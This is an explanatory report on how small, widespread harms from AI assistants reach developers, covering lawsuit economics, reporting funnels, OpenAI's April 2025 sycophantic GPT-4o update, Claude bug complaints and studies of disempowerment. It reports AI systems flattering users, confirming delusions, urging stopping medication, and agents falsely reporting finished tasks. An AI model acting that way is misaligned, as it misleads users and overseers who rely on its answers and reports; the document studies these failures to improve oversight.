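# How small, widespread harms from AI assistants can reach developers and prompt a correction

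## Why harms too small to sue over rarely reach the developer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks in ordinary language. An assistant's developer is the company that trains it and can change how it behaves. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that general-purpose AI systems have reached billions of users since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. At that scale, a fault that does each person very little harm can do a lot of harm in total.

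A dispersed harm is spread over many people, each of whom loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. An assistant might give wrong advice that costs someone 30 dollars, or flatter a user in a way that hardens their position in a quarrel. Deaths and serious injuries bring lawsuits and press coverage, but harms this small usually bring neither, so the developer may never hear of them.

A developer needs a correction signal before it corrects a fault. This is information that reaches the developer, identifies the fault and gives it a reason to fix it. Many angry messages may show that users are unhappy without showing which behaviour made them so, and a company may receive a precise description of a fault but gain nothing by fixing it. A channel is any route by which news of harm can travel from users to a developer, such as a feedback button, a complaint database or a lawsuit.

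### The economics of not suing

A lawsuit can prompt a correction because the claimant's filings describe what went wrong and the prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to change. But suing over a 30-dollar loss costs far more than the loss itself. Bronsteen and Fiss explain in *The Class Action Rule* that when someone harms each member of a large group slightly, any one victim would have to spend more on a lawyer than they could win, and so does not sue.

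Judge Richard Posner faced this problem in *Carnegie v. Household International* (2004). A bank and a tax preparer had made loans to people waiting for their tax refunds, often at annual interest rates above 100 percent, and lawsuits on behalf of 17 million borrowers accused the two firms of hiding their dealings with each other. An earlier settlement, which the courts had thrown out as unfair, capped damages at $15 for a single loan and $30 for several. Even with those caps, the claims came to between $255 million and $510 million. Posner still expected no borrower to sue individually if the group case failed, because "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". He therefore let the case proceed as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone harmed in the same way.

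Lawyers call a claim that costs more to pursue than it can return a negative-value claim. Kalven and Rosenfield examined the problem in a classic 1941 article, *The Contemporary Function of the Class Suit*, written while the New Deal was building up the American regulatory agencies. According to a later reassessment, *Class Actions in the Administrative State*, the article's lasting contribution was to connect these claims with public agencies' limited capacity to enforce the law. A regulator can sometimes step in where private people do not sue, but it has to know about the harm first and choose which cases to pursue.

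In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: how much the company and the authorities each know about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it does, how likely it is to be sued, and what each system costs to run. A large AI developer can afford a great many 30-dollar payments, so for dispersed harm the weak point is the likelihood of a suit. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell gives two reasons why a suit may never come, and both can apply to bad advice from an assistant: the harm may be hard to trace to its source, or it may be highly dispersed.

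The companion paper sets this out in a small model. A company spends an amount *x* on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best if the company minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x + p(x)h*

A company that can pay in full, but responds only to the threat of lawsuits, minimises something else:

*x + p(x)qh*

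Here *q* is the probability that someone sues once the harm has happened. The developer expects to pay for only that fraction of the harm, so it takes only as much care as a harm of that smaller size would justify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault would cost users $3 million in total, and that $50,000 of testing would lower the chance of the fault by ten percentage points. The testing would save users $300,000 on average, so it is worth doing. But if lawsuits recover only one dollar of every hundred lost, the testing would save the developer an average of $3,000 in damages, and a developer that considers only damages will skip it.

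Real developers have concerns besides lawsuits, such as losing dissatisfied users to rivals. But a developer still has to find out why users are dissatisfied, so an extension of Shavell's model may matter more here than the basic version. The basic version assumes that the company knows how much harm it might do. In the extension, the company has only partial knowledge, and if it underestimates the harm, it takes even less care than it would because of the low chance of a suit alone. A developer that hears nothing from its users has little information to correct its estimate. Shavell's remedy for a low chance of suit is regulation, but the regulator in his model knows the average size of the harm, which a real regulator may not know when users don't report it.

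Cost is not the only obstacle in court. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the law firm AWO tested UK law against four imagined cases, including an assistant that gives wrong advice about housing and benefits claims. Smakman (2025) reports in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* that they struggled to find an effective legal route to redress in any of the four. Data-protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes personal data, but not to an account of how the assistant worked in their own case, so evidence is hard to obtain. The standard of care is also poorly defined, so it is unclear whether a developer has breached it when its assistant invents a point of law.

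Laws that require companies to report incidents also do little about dispersed harm, because they are aimed at grave events. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", but Mengesha and colleagues point out that its definition leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily call serious. California's law on the most advanced models is narrower still. It covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system, but not harms like a missed refund.

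### The steps from harm to correction

If nobody sues, a harm normally leads to a correction only after five steps. The user notices the harm, attributes it to the assistant and reports it. Someone then combines the reports to find patterns that no single report shows. Finally, the developer acts.

Harm from an AI assistant can be hard to notice because a wrong answer can look just like a right one. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and collected 575,000 that it classed as about harms from AI. Some came from people whose AI agents had reported success on jobs they had not done. One user was told repeatedly that a system was "fully set up" and discovered only by testing it that part of it had never been set up. Without the test, the user would not have known there was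 a problem to post about. Smakman argues that as people come to rely on an assistant, they may stop examining its suggestions and so miss the problem altogether.

Attributing a harm means tracing it to the assistant, and then to a particular model version or behaviour. The user can do only the first step. Someone who misses a refund may blame the shop or their own slowness, and never think of the assistant they consulted three weeks earlier. Even a user who suspects the assistant may not be sure that the episode counts as a harm. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, mention earlier research in which participants had this doubt about algorithms, especially when they did not know what other people had experienced. The developer has to do the second step, and needs to know at least roughly what the user asked and when.

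Reporting takes time and seldom benefits the reporter, so the people who do it are unlikely to be typical of those harmed. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users, for instance, are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Their collection of posts does include small harms, such as incorrect tax advice, and their classification has a category for "low-severity annoyances and minor inconveniences". But specific faults are hard to pick out from general complaints. The label for user frustration applied to 45 percent of the posts, many of them routine complaints about usability. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that about three in ten of the posts their filter had selected did not belong.

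Dai and colleagues argue that one bad experience does not by itself show that an AI system has a fault, but many similar ones may. They propose permanent reporting systems to gather these experiences, and in their account much depends on who runs them. A developer can compare the reports with its record of updates and change the product directly, but it can also define the problem too narrowly or ignore what it finds. A government office or a charity can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain and cannot change the product.

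### How 100,000 losses become 100 reports

The three steps that depend on the user can go into a simple formula:

**expected reports = people exposed × harm rate × chance of noticing × chance of attributing × chance of reporting**

Exposure is the number of people or conversations in which the harm could have occurred, and the harm rate is the share of them in which it did. The reporting rate is the share of harmed people who report the harm through a given channel. It equals the chance that a harmed person notices a loss, times the chance that someone who notices it blames the assistant, times the chance that someone who blames the assistant reports it through that channel.

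In the refund example, which is invented, an assistant wrongly tells users that the deadline for claiming a refund has passed. The users believe it, so they do not claim and lose 30 dollars each. Every number in the table is illustrative.

| Stage | Share who reach it from the stage before | People |
|---|---|---|
| Use the assistant | – | 100,000,000 |
| Lose 30 dollars | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Notice the loss | 0.2 | 20,000 |
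| Attribute it to the assistant | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| Report it | 0.01 | 100 |

Users have lost 3 million dollars, but the 100 people who report it are only one user in a million and lost 3,000 dollars in total. Their messages are mixed in with other complaints and may not look alike. One person may name a shop, another an airline, and a third may say only that the assistant "gets dates wrong". The steepest drop comes at the last step, where 99 out of 100 people who know what happened don't report it. An easier way to report would help with that, but it wouldn't help the 80,000 who never learn that they could have had their money back.

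The formula is much less useful for estimating harm from the number of reports. A hundred reports could also come from just 1,000 harmed users, if half of them noticed, four in five of those blamed the assistant and one in four of those reported it. The total loss would then be 30,000 dollars, and an expensive fix might not be worth making. The developer can't tell from the count which situation it is in. Changes in the count over time are ambiguous too because, as Mengesha and colleagues stress, raw incident counts mix together people's readiness to report, the scale of use and the actual frequency of harm.

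They show how much this matters with a far graver harm. Using published figures, they estimated how many conversations US users had with AI systems while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the system encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the total rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from roughly 60 percent to a third. These are rough estimates, which extend figures from OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, to other companies' products. Still, the estimate for 2024 is far higher than the two matching cases for that year in the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports.

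### When the user is pleased

The second invented case, the quarrel example, involves no money. A user describes a dispute with a sister and asks who is right. The assistant sides with the user, although a fair reading would find fault on both sides. This is an example of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users instead of giving them accurate answers or good advice. The user feels vindicated and does not apologise, and the quarrel becomes harder to resolve.

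Here the chance of noticing the harm is close to zero, so almost no reports arrive, whether the assistant has done this to a thousand people or to ten million (again, illustrative numbers). The sister bears part of the harm and may well notice that the user has become more stubborn, but she has no reason to suspect an assistant. Commercial pressure might push a developer to fix the refund error, but here it can discourage a fix, because a user who enjoys being told they are right has a reason to come back.

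*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, drew on three public collections and warns that these favour sudden, alarming events. Harms that build up slowly, such as subtle persuasion, rarely produce a distinct event that anyone could report, and the study concludes that its figures probably undercount them. Some users do recognise flattery. "Sycophancy and excessive agreement" is one of the themes that Rowe and colleagues extracted from Reddit posts, though none of the 47 subcategories in their final classification has that name. These posts come from people who recognised the flattery, not from those it persuaded. For harms too diffuse, private or personal for people to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

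### Five questions for any channel

Channels lose news of harm at different points, and a channel that works well for the refund error may be useless for the quarrel. Five questions make it possible to compare them:

1. Which harms enter the channel? Some channels depend on a user who has noticed a loss, while others can pick up behaviour that nobody complained about.
2. Who uses it? If the people who report differ from the people harmed, the channel may direct the developer's attention to the wrong faults.
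3. Does anyone know the exposure? A count of reports becomes a rate only when someone can divide it by the number of people or conversations in which the harm could have occurred.
4. Does the developer see the result, in enough detail to trace the harm to a behaviour it can change?
5. Does the developer have a reason to act, such as a legal duty, a cost it would otherwise bear, or the risk of losing users?

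## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

Users can reach a developer most directly through a feedback button. ChatGPT shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with its answers, and OpenAI collects the clicks. In April 2025, those clicks helped make an updated version of the assistant sycophantic. OpenAI reversed the update within days, after users complained loudly in public.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a day-by-day account. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, as a stopgap, they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday 28 April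 they started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so even a fault that lasted a few days could reach a very large number of people. OpenAI found that, besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, which could worsen a quarrel with a sister, for example.

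### How ratings became a training signal

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The resulting model depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

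OpenAI did not give the weights in its account, but a toy version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Let *P* be an answer's score on the main signal, *U* its score from users' ratings, and *w* the weight on those ratings:

*reward = (1 − w)P + wU*

Suppose an even-handed answer about the quarrel scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The even-handed answer has the higher combined score when *w* is 0.2, at 0.74 to 0.66, but the flattering one leads by 0.72 to 0.68 when *w* is 0.4. The flattering answer scores higher whenever *w* is above one third, even though neither answer has changed and nobody has asked for flattery.

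In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Employees more bluntly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that training had put too much weight on the exchanges that users liked. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff.

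It is unclear how new this use of ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently never trained on the ratings in this way before, even though it had collected them for a couple of years. But in its first post, OpenAI had described such ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models.

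A thumbs-down is often useful because, as OpenAI points out, it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because it records only that someone liked an answer when they read it. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, later found that users also rate harmful conversations highly.

### Why the update passed its tests

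Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of test questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The April update generally did well on these. None of OpenAI's tests for deciding on releases tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

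OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. Four employees told the reporters that one candidate, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The tests had little chance of catching the fault because they measured users' approval, which OpenAI had just trained the model to win.

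The last check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them reported that HH felt slightly off. OpenAI's account and the newspaper's differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The testers' objection was qualitative, while the A/B test produced numbers that favoured release. OpenAI followed the test results and later called that the wrong decision.

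### What public complaints added

Users began complaining as soon as the update was out. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Dai and colleagues, who argue for permanent reporting systems, recount that others posted answers in which it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Some of these posts came from ordinary use, and others from a kind of amateur safety testing by people who wanted to see how far the flattery would go.

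A screenshot on X lets other people judge the question and reply for themselves, try something similar and post what they get, whereas a thumbs-down records only that one person disliked one answer. Dai and colleagues argue that the fault suited this process unusually well because it seemed to affect everyone, whatever they used ChatGPT for, and was easy to demonstrate in a funny or alarming post. They conjecture that likes and reposts on X then worked as a rough form of aggregation, from which OpenAI could see both that the problem was widespread and that people agreed it was a problem.

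The timing and the newspaper's account both fit that conjecture. OpenAI mentioned only "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", without separating public posts from the rest, so nobody outside the company can say how much the posts contributed. The problem was also unusually easy to trace to the update, because the model's manner had changed abruptly and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced on X that Friday that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". A developer that hears of a sudden fault just after a release has good reason to suspect the release and can reverse it.

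The remedy was incomplete, however. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG, but this was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. The rollback removed the increase in flattery that users had noticed between the two versions, but the flattery already present in GG remained.

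### Delusions that built up over weeks

In March, before the update, Altman and other leaders received a burst of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to colleagues and asked them to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for psychological distress, so the company could not tell how common such conversations were.

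Around the time of the rollback, Reddit users were describing people who had developed "spiritual delusions" while talking to ChatGPT. Many of these cases had lasted for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI responded more slowly to the delusions than to the flattery, and suggest two reasons. The first is that the delusions were harder to fix, since the problem seemed to grow out of long use and a rollback would not remove it. They also speculate that Reddit threads and magazine features, which tell one person's story at a time, are less persuasive evidence of a systematic fault than thousands of similar posts on X. The first reason alone may explain the slower response.

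In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a new default model that validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and in October it added an update to help the model recognise distress. By then the newspaper had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom had died. OpenAI had also started to measure the problem directly. In a sample of conversations, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Emails and Reddit threads could not have provided that figure, because it required access to the conversations of people who had not complained.

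Public posts might have given an earlier warning that people were using the assistant in a new way. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about using it for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7 percent of the total in January 2023 to 3 percent by the end of the period, and the rise began around GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. The researchers then ran the posts in chronological order through a program that raises an alert when a topic becomes significantly more common. The earliest alert about therapy came on 29 October 2024, six months before the flattering update.

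An alert of this kind is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers picked the therapy topic by hand, when everyone already knew that it had mattered. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, and it is unclear whether anyone would have thought that worth investigating. Many people who wrote about therapy were also pleased, and a fifth of those posts described how ChatGPT had helped. OpenAI had already named emotional reliance as a possible concern in an August 2024 safety document. It could have learned from the Reddit posts that the concern was becoming more pressing, but not which behaviour to change.

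### When users want the old model back

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and users' complaints shifted to the loss of the older model. Over the next week the same Reddit forum received about 700 posts a day, compared with a three-year average of 125. Dai and colleagues counted 552 posts that objected to the removal of GPT-4o or to users' loss of control. Of the 1,332 posts that complained about the change in any way, at least 30.5 percent involved emotional support or attachment, although an OpenAI study had found that only 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship and social or emotional matters. On X, users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o. The Free Press Journal reports that Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University examined nearly 1,500 posts there from the week of the withdrawal and found that 22 percent described the model as a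 companion.

OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently retire the model, it said some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, but the protests resumed. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described people trying to recreate the model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to Silberling (2026) in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*.

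OpenAI gave way to public pressure twice in 2025, first from people who found GPT-4o too flattering and then from people who missed it. The second group may have had good reasons, since a user can value a friendly tone without wanting flattery or bad advice. But a count of angry posts does not show which of these users want, and a developer that follows the loudest complaints may bring back the flattery along with the warmth. In later models, OpenAI responded by letting users adjust warmth and enthusiasm themselves.

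OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do what the protesters wanted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

### Why complaints about Claude were hard to read

Both of these changes reached many people at once. Public complaints are much harder to interpret when a fault affects only some users some of the time, as Anthropic discovered in the summer of 2025. Users reported for weeks that Claude's answers had become worse, and the company eventually traced the decline to three separate bugs.

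Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that from 5 August the company's system sent some requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for a different purpose. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased the number of misdirected requests, which reached 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected. Their follow-up messages were then likely to go to the same wrong server, so one person could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none.

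The other two bugs began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes made a model discard the most probable next word, and it was so erratic that the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Each bug had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms, which produced what Anthropic called a "confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause" (quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

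Anthropic gives further reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug. The company also had no reliable way to match online complaints with recent changes to its systems. Complaints surged on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but nobody immediately connected the two.

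It was also possible that nothing was wrong. The Decoder reported that when users made similar complaints in August 2024, Anthropic investigated and found no widespread problem. People get poor results from an assistant for a day, read that others have too, and conclude that it has got worse. Developers would waste a lot of effort if they treated every wave of complaints as evidence of a real fault, but once they are used to false alarms, they will be slow to recognise a fault when there is one.

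Much the same thing happened in spring 2026. Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code between early March and mid-April, and each damaged its performance for a different group of users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* said that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Meanwhile, Fortune (2026) reported that users and competitors were speculating that Anthropic was deliberately weakening the product to save computing power. Anthropic credited the fixes to people who had used the tool's feedback command or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. LeadDev described one user who had analysed 6,852 of her own session files to show that Claude had begun editing code before reading enough of it.

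Programmers can do this because they keep records and can see when code fails. The person who missed a 30-dollar refund has probably forgotten what they asked. If the wrong deadline appears in only 0.8 percent of answers, anyone who repeats the question will most likely get the right deadline.

### What OpenAI promised and what it now tests

After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give expert testers more influence, add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and provide fuller notes on each update. These commitments address the specific failures of the April process, but OpenAI set them itself and decides whether it has met them.

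OpenAI's system cards, the documents in which it reports safety tests of its models, give a partial view of what followed. In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for mental health conversations. In August 2026 it published its first dedicated tests for users under 18. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes conversations in which signs of self-harm emerge gradually and a test of whether the model encourages emotional reliance in teenagers. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both.

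Many of these tests come from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, so users' experiences now influence what OpenAI checks before a release. OpenAI warns that it deliberately chose hard cases and that the scores do not show how often failures occur in ordinary use. The tests also mainly measure whether an answer breaks a safety policy, and an assistant that wrongly takes one sister's side in a family quarrel may not break any.

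## What Anthropic found in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Feedback buttons and public complaints depend on users noticing that something is wrong, but a developer can also search conversations for harm that nobody has reported. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?*, using 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, found that severe cases were rare and that users tended to rate potentially harmful conversations more highly than others.

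### Three kinds of potential harm

The researchers looked for a harm they call disempowerment, which they define as an assistant moving someone towards inaccurate beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that do not fit their values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or nudge them into ranking economic needs above the environment when they would not normally do so. Or the person might be short of time and ask the assistant to write their public comment, which then fails to express their view.

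The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. They rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for distorted beliefs is severe if, for instance, the assistant confirms a delusion. For value judgments, it is severe if the user systematically leaves moral questions to the assistant, and for actions, if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude wrote.

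The researchers also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the assistant, dependence on it, and habit of treating it as an authority. Potential for harm was generally more common when these were more pronounced.

### How the researchers used Clio

Anthropic has a tool called Clio for studying conversations on this scale. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain that it uses AI models to find patterns across millions of conversations, so that human reviewers do not have to read them. Sharma and colleagues used it in four steps:

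1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that were unlikely to matter, such as purely technical work. This left 110,233, about 7 percent of the total.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining conversations against written definitions of each kind of harm.
3. The same model wrote short descriptions of what the user and the assistant had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases in place of exact quotations.

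To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. In a separate check, the first step wrongly discarded about 12 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm.

Fifty conversations are too few to show how accurate the counts of rare harms are. The model rated roughly 1,140 conversations as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. If it had wrongly given that rating to one in every 200 conversations that passed the first step, nearly half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

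### How often the harms appeared

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers put the rates for the other two kinds of severe potential between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. An unofficial summary, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, gives more exact figures. The table gives all these rates per 100,000 conversations.

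| Kind of harm | Severe potential | Signs that harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 76 | 48 |
| Distorted value judgments | 48 | none found |
| Distorted actions | 17 | 18 |

The last column can exceed the one before it because the researchers also looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential. They consider the figures in that column minimums, since someone who acts on bad advice may never return to the conversation to mention it.

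About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Software development made up about 40 percent of conversations, and fewer than 1 percent of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, compared with about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Severe cases were rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs if its rate matched Claude's.

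Claude caused distorted beliefs more often by agreeing too readily with something the user already believed than by inventing facts, which was seldom the cause. These beliefs were most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong. Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told some users to leave. Users usually asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

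A developer would also want to know whether a new model had made things worse. The researchers studied the trend in conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones. In these conversations, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between October 2024 and November 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the researchers could not attribute the rise to any model. The increase was gradual, and the people giving ratings may have changed too. For example, as models improved at coding, fewer people may have rated coding failures, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the total.

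### Why users approved of harmful conversations

Sharma and colleagues also compared potential harm with users' ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8 percent of the 563,612 rated interactions. For each of the three harms, the share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for that harm. It was also higher where users had visibly adopted false beliefs.

Ratings fell well below average only where there were signs that a distorted value judgment or action had followed. These signs often included regret, and some users had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and then written things like "it wasn't me". The low ratings therefore partly reflect the method, because the researchers identified many of these cases by looking for unhappy users, who would be likely to give poor ratings anyway. The result for value judgments is especially uncertain because the researchers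 never found a confirmed example to test that part of their classifier on.

The high ratings are more informative, though they do not prove that users preferred the harmful behaviour. A rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. The researchers found the same pattern within each subject area, so the mix of subjects does not explain it, even if people with personal troubles are more grateful for help than programmers are.

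This is a serious problem for any channel that depends on users noticing harm. Some users in the study came to believe that others were conspiring against them, and then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most still held those beliefs when the conversation ended. These people would not complain, and they might rate their conversations positively. Someone whose message to an ex-partner went badly is more likely to complain, because that person has seen the result.

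Feedback may even improve as harm increases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of users would give a thumbs-up to a balanced answer about a quarrel and 85 percent to a flattering one. If the assistant switched from balanced answers to flattering ones, the developer would see thumbs-down ratings fall from 200 to 150 per 1,000, even though the flattering answers did more harm.

### Whether training would correct the problem

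Sharma and colleagues found that users often approved of potentially harmful conversations, then tested whether Anthropic's training might favour harmful answers too. They examined a preference model, which learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new answers during training. The one they examined was also meant to reward honesty and harmlessness.

The researchers had Claude write 3,600 realistic conversations, each ending with a message that invited a harmful reply, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and another model judged which answers supported disempowerment. From a small number of these answers, the researchers picked the one that the preference model scored highest, then repeated this with larger numbers, up to all 32. Choosing from more answers imitates stronger training pressure, so if the preference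 model favoured harmful answers, they should have become more common among those picked as the number grew.

Harmful answers became neither much more nor much less common. Users seemed to like conversations with such answers. The preference model did not favor them, but it also did little to discourage them. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the result does not show how often Claude gives harmful answers in ordinary use.

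Some of the judgments behind the test are also debatable. In one example, a parent asks whether to let a screaming three-year-old watch ten more minutes of television. Both answers recommend refusing, but one is more commanding and the other adds that the parent knows the child best. The researchers' grader classed the more commanding answer as disempowering, while the preference model scored it higher, at 1.25 to 0.56. A parent dealing with a tantrum might reasonably prefer it too. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users' ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and that their grader sometimes treated near-identical answers differently.

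### Experiments with real quarrels

Conversation data cannot show whether flattering advice changes what people do afterwards. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this experimentally in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Their 2025 preprint covered two experiments with 1,604 participants, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third, for a total of 2,405.

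The researchers first asked 11 AI models for advice, and the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other Reddit users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. The 11 models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, so current assistants may do better or worse.

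In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds of messages. Half talked to a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial assistants did, and half to one that disapproved. Those who were endorsed rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also rated the answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13 percent more likely to want to use it again. Participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

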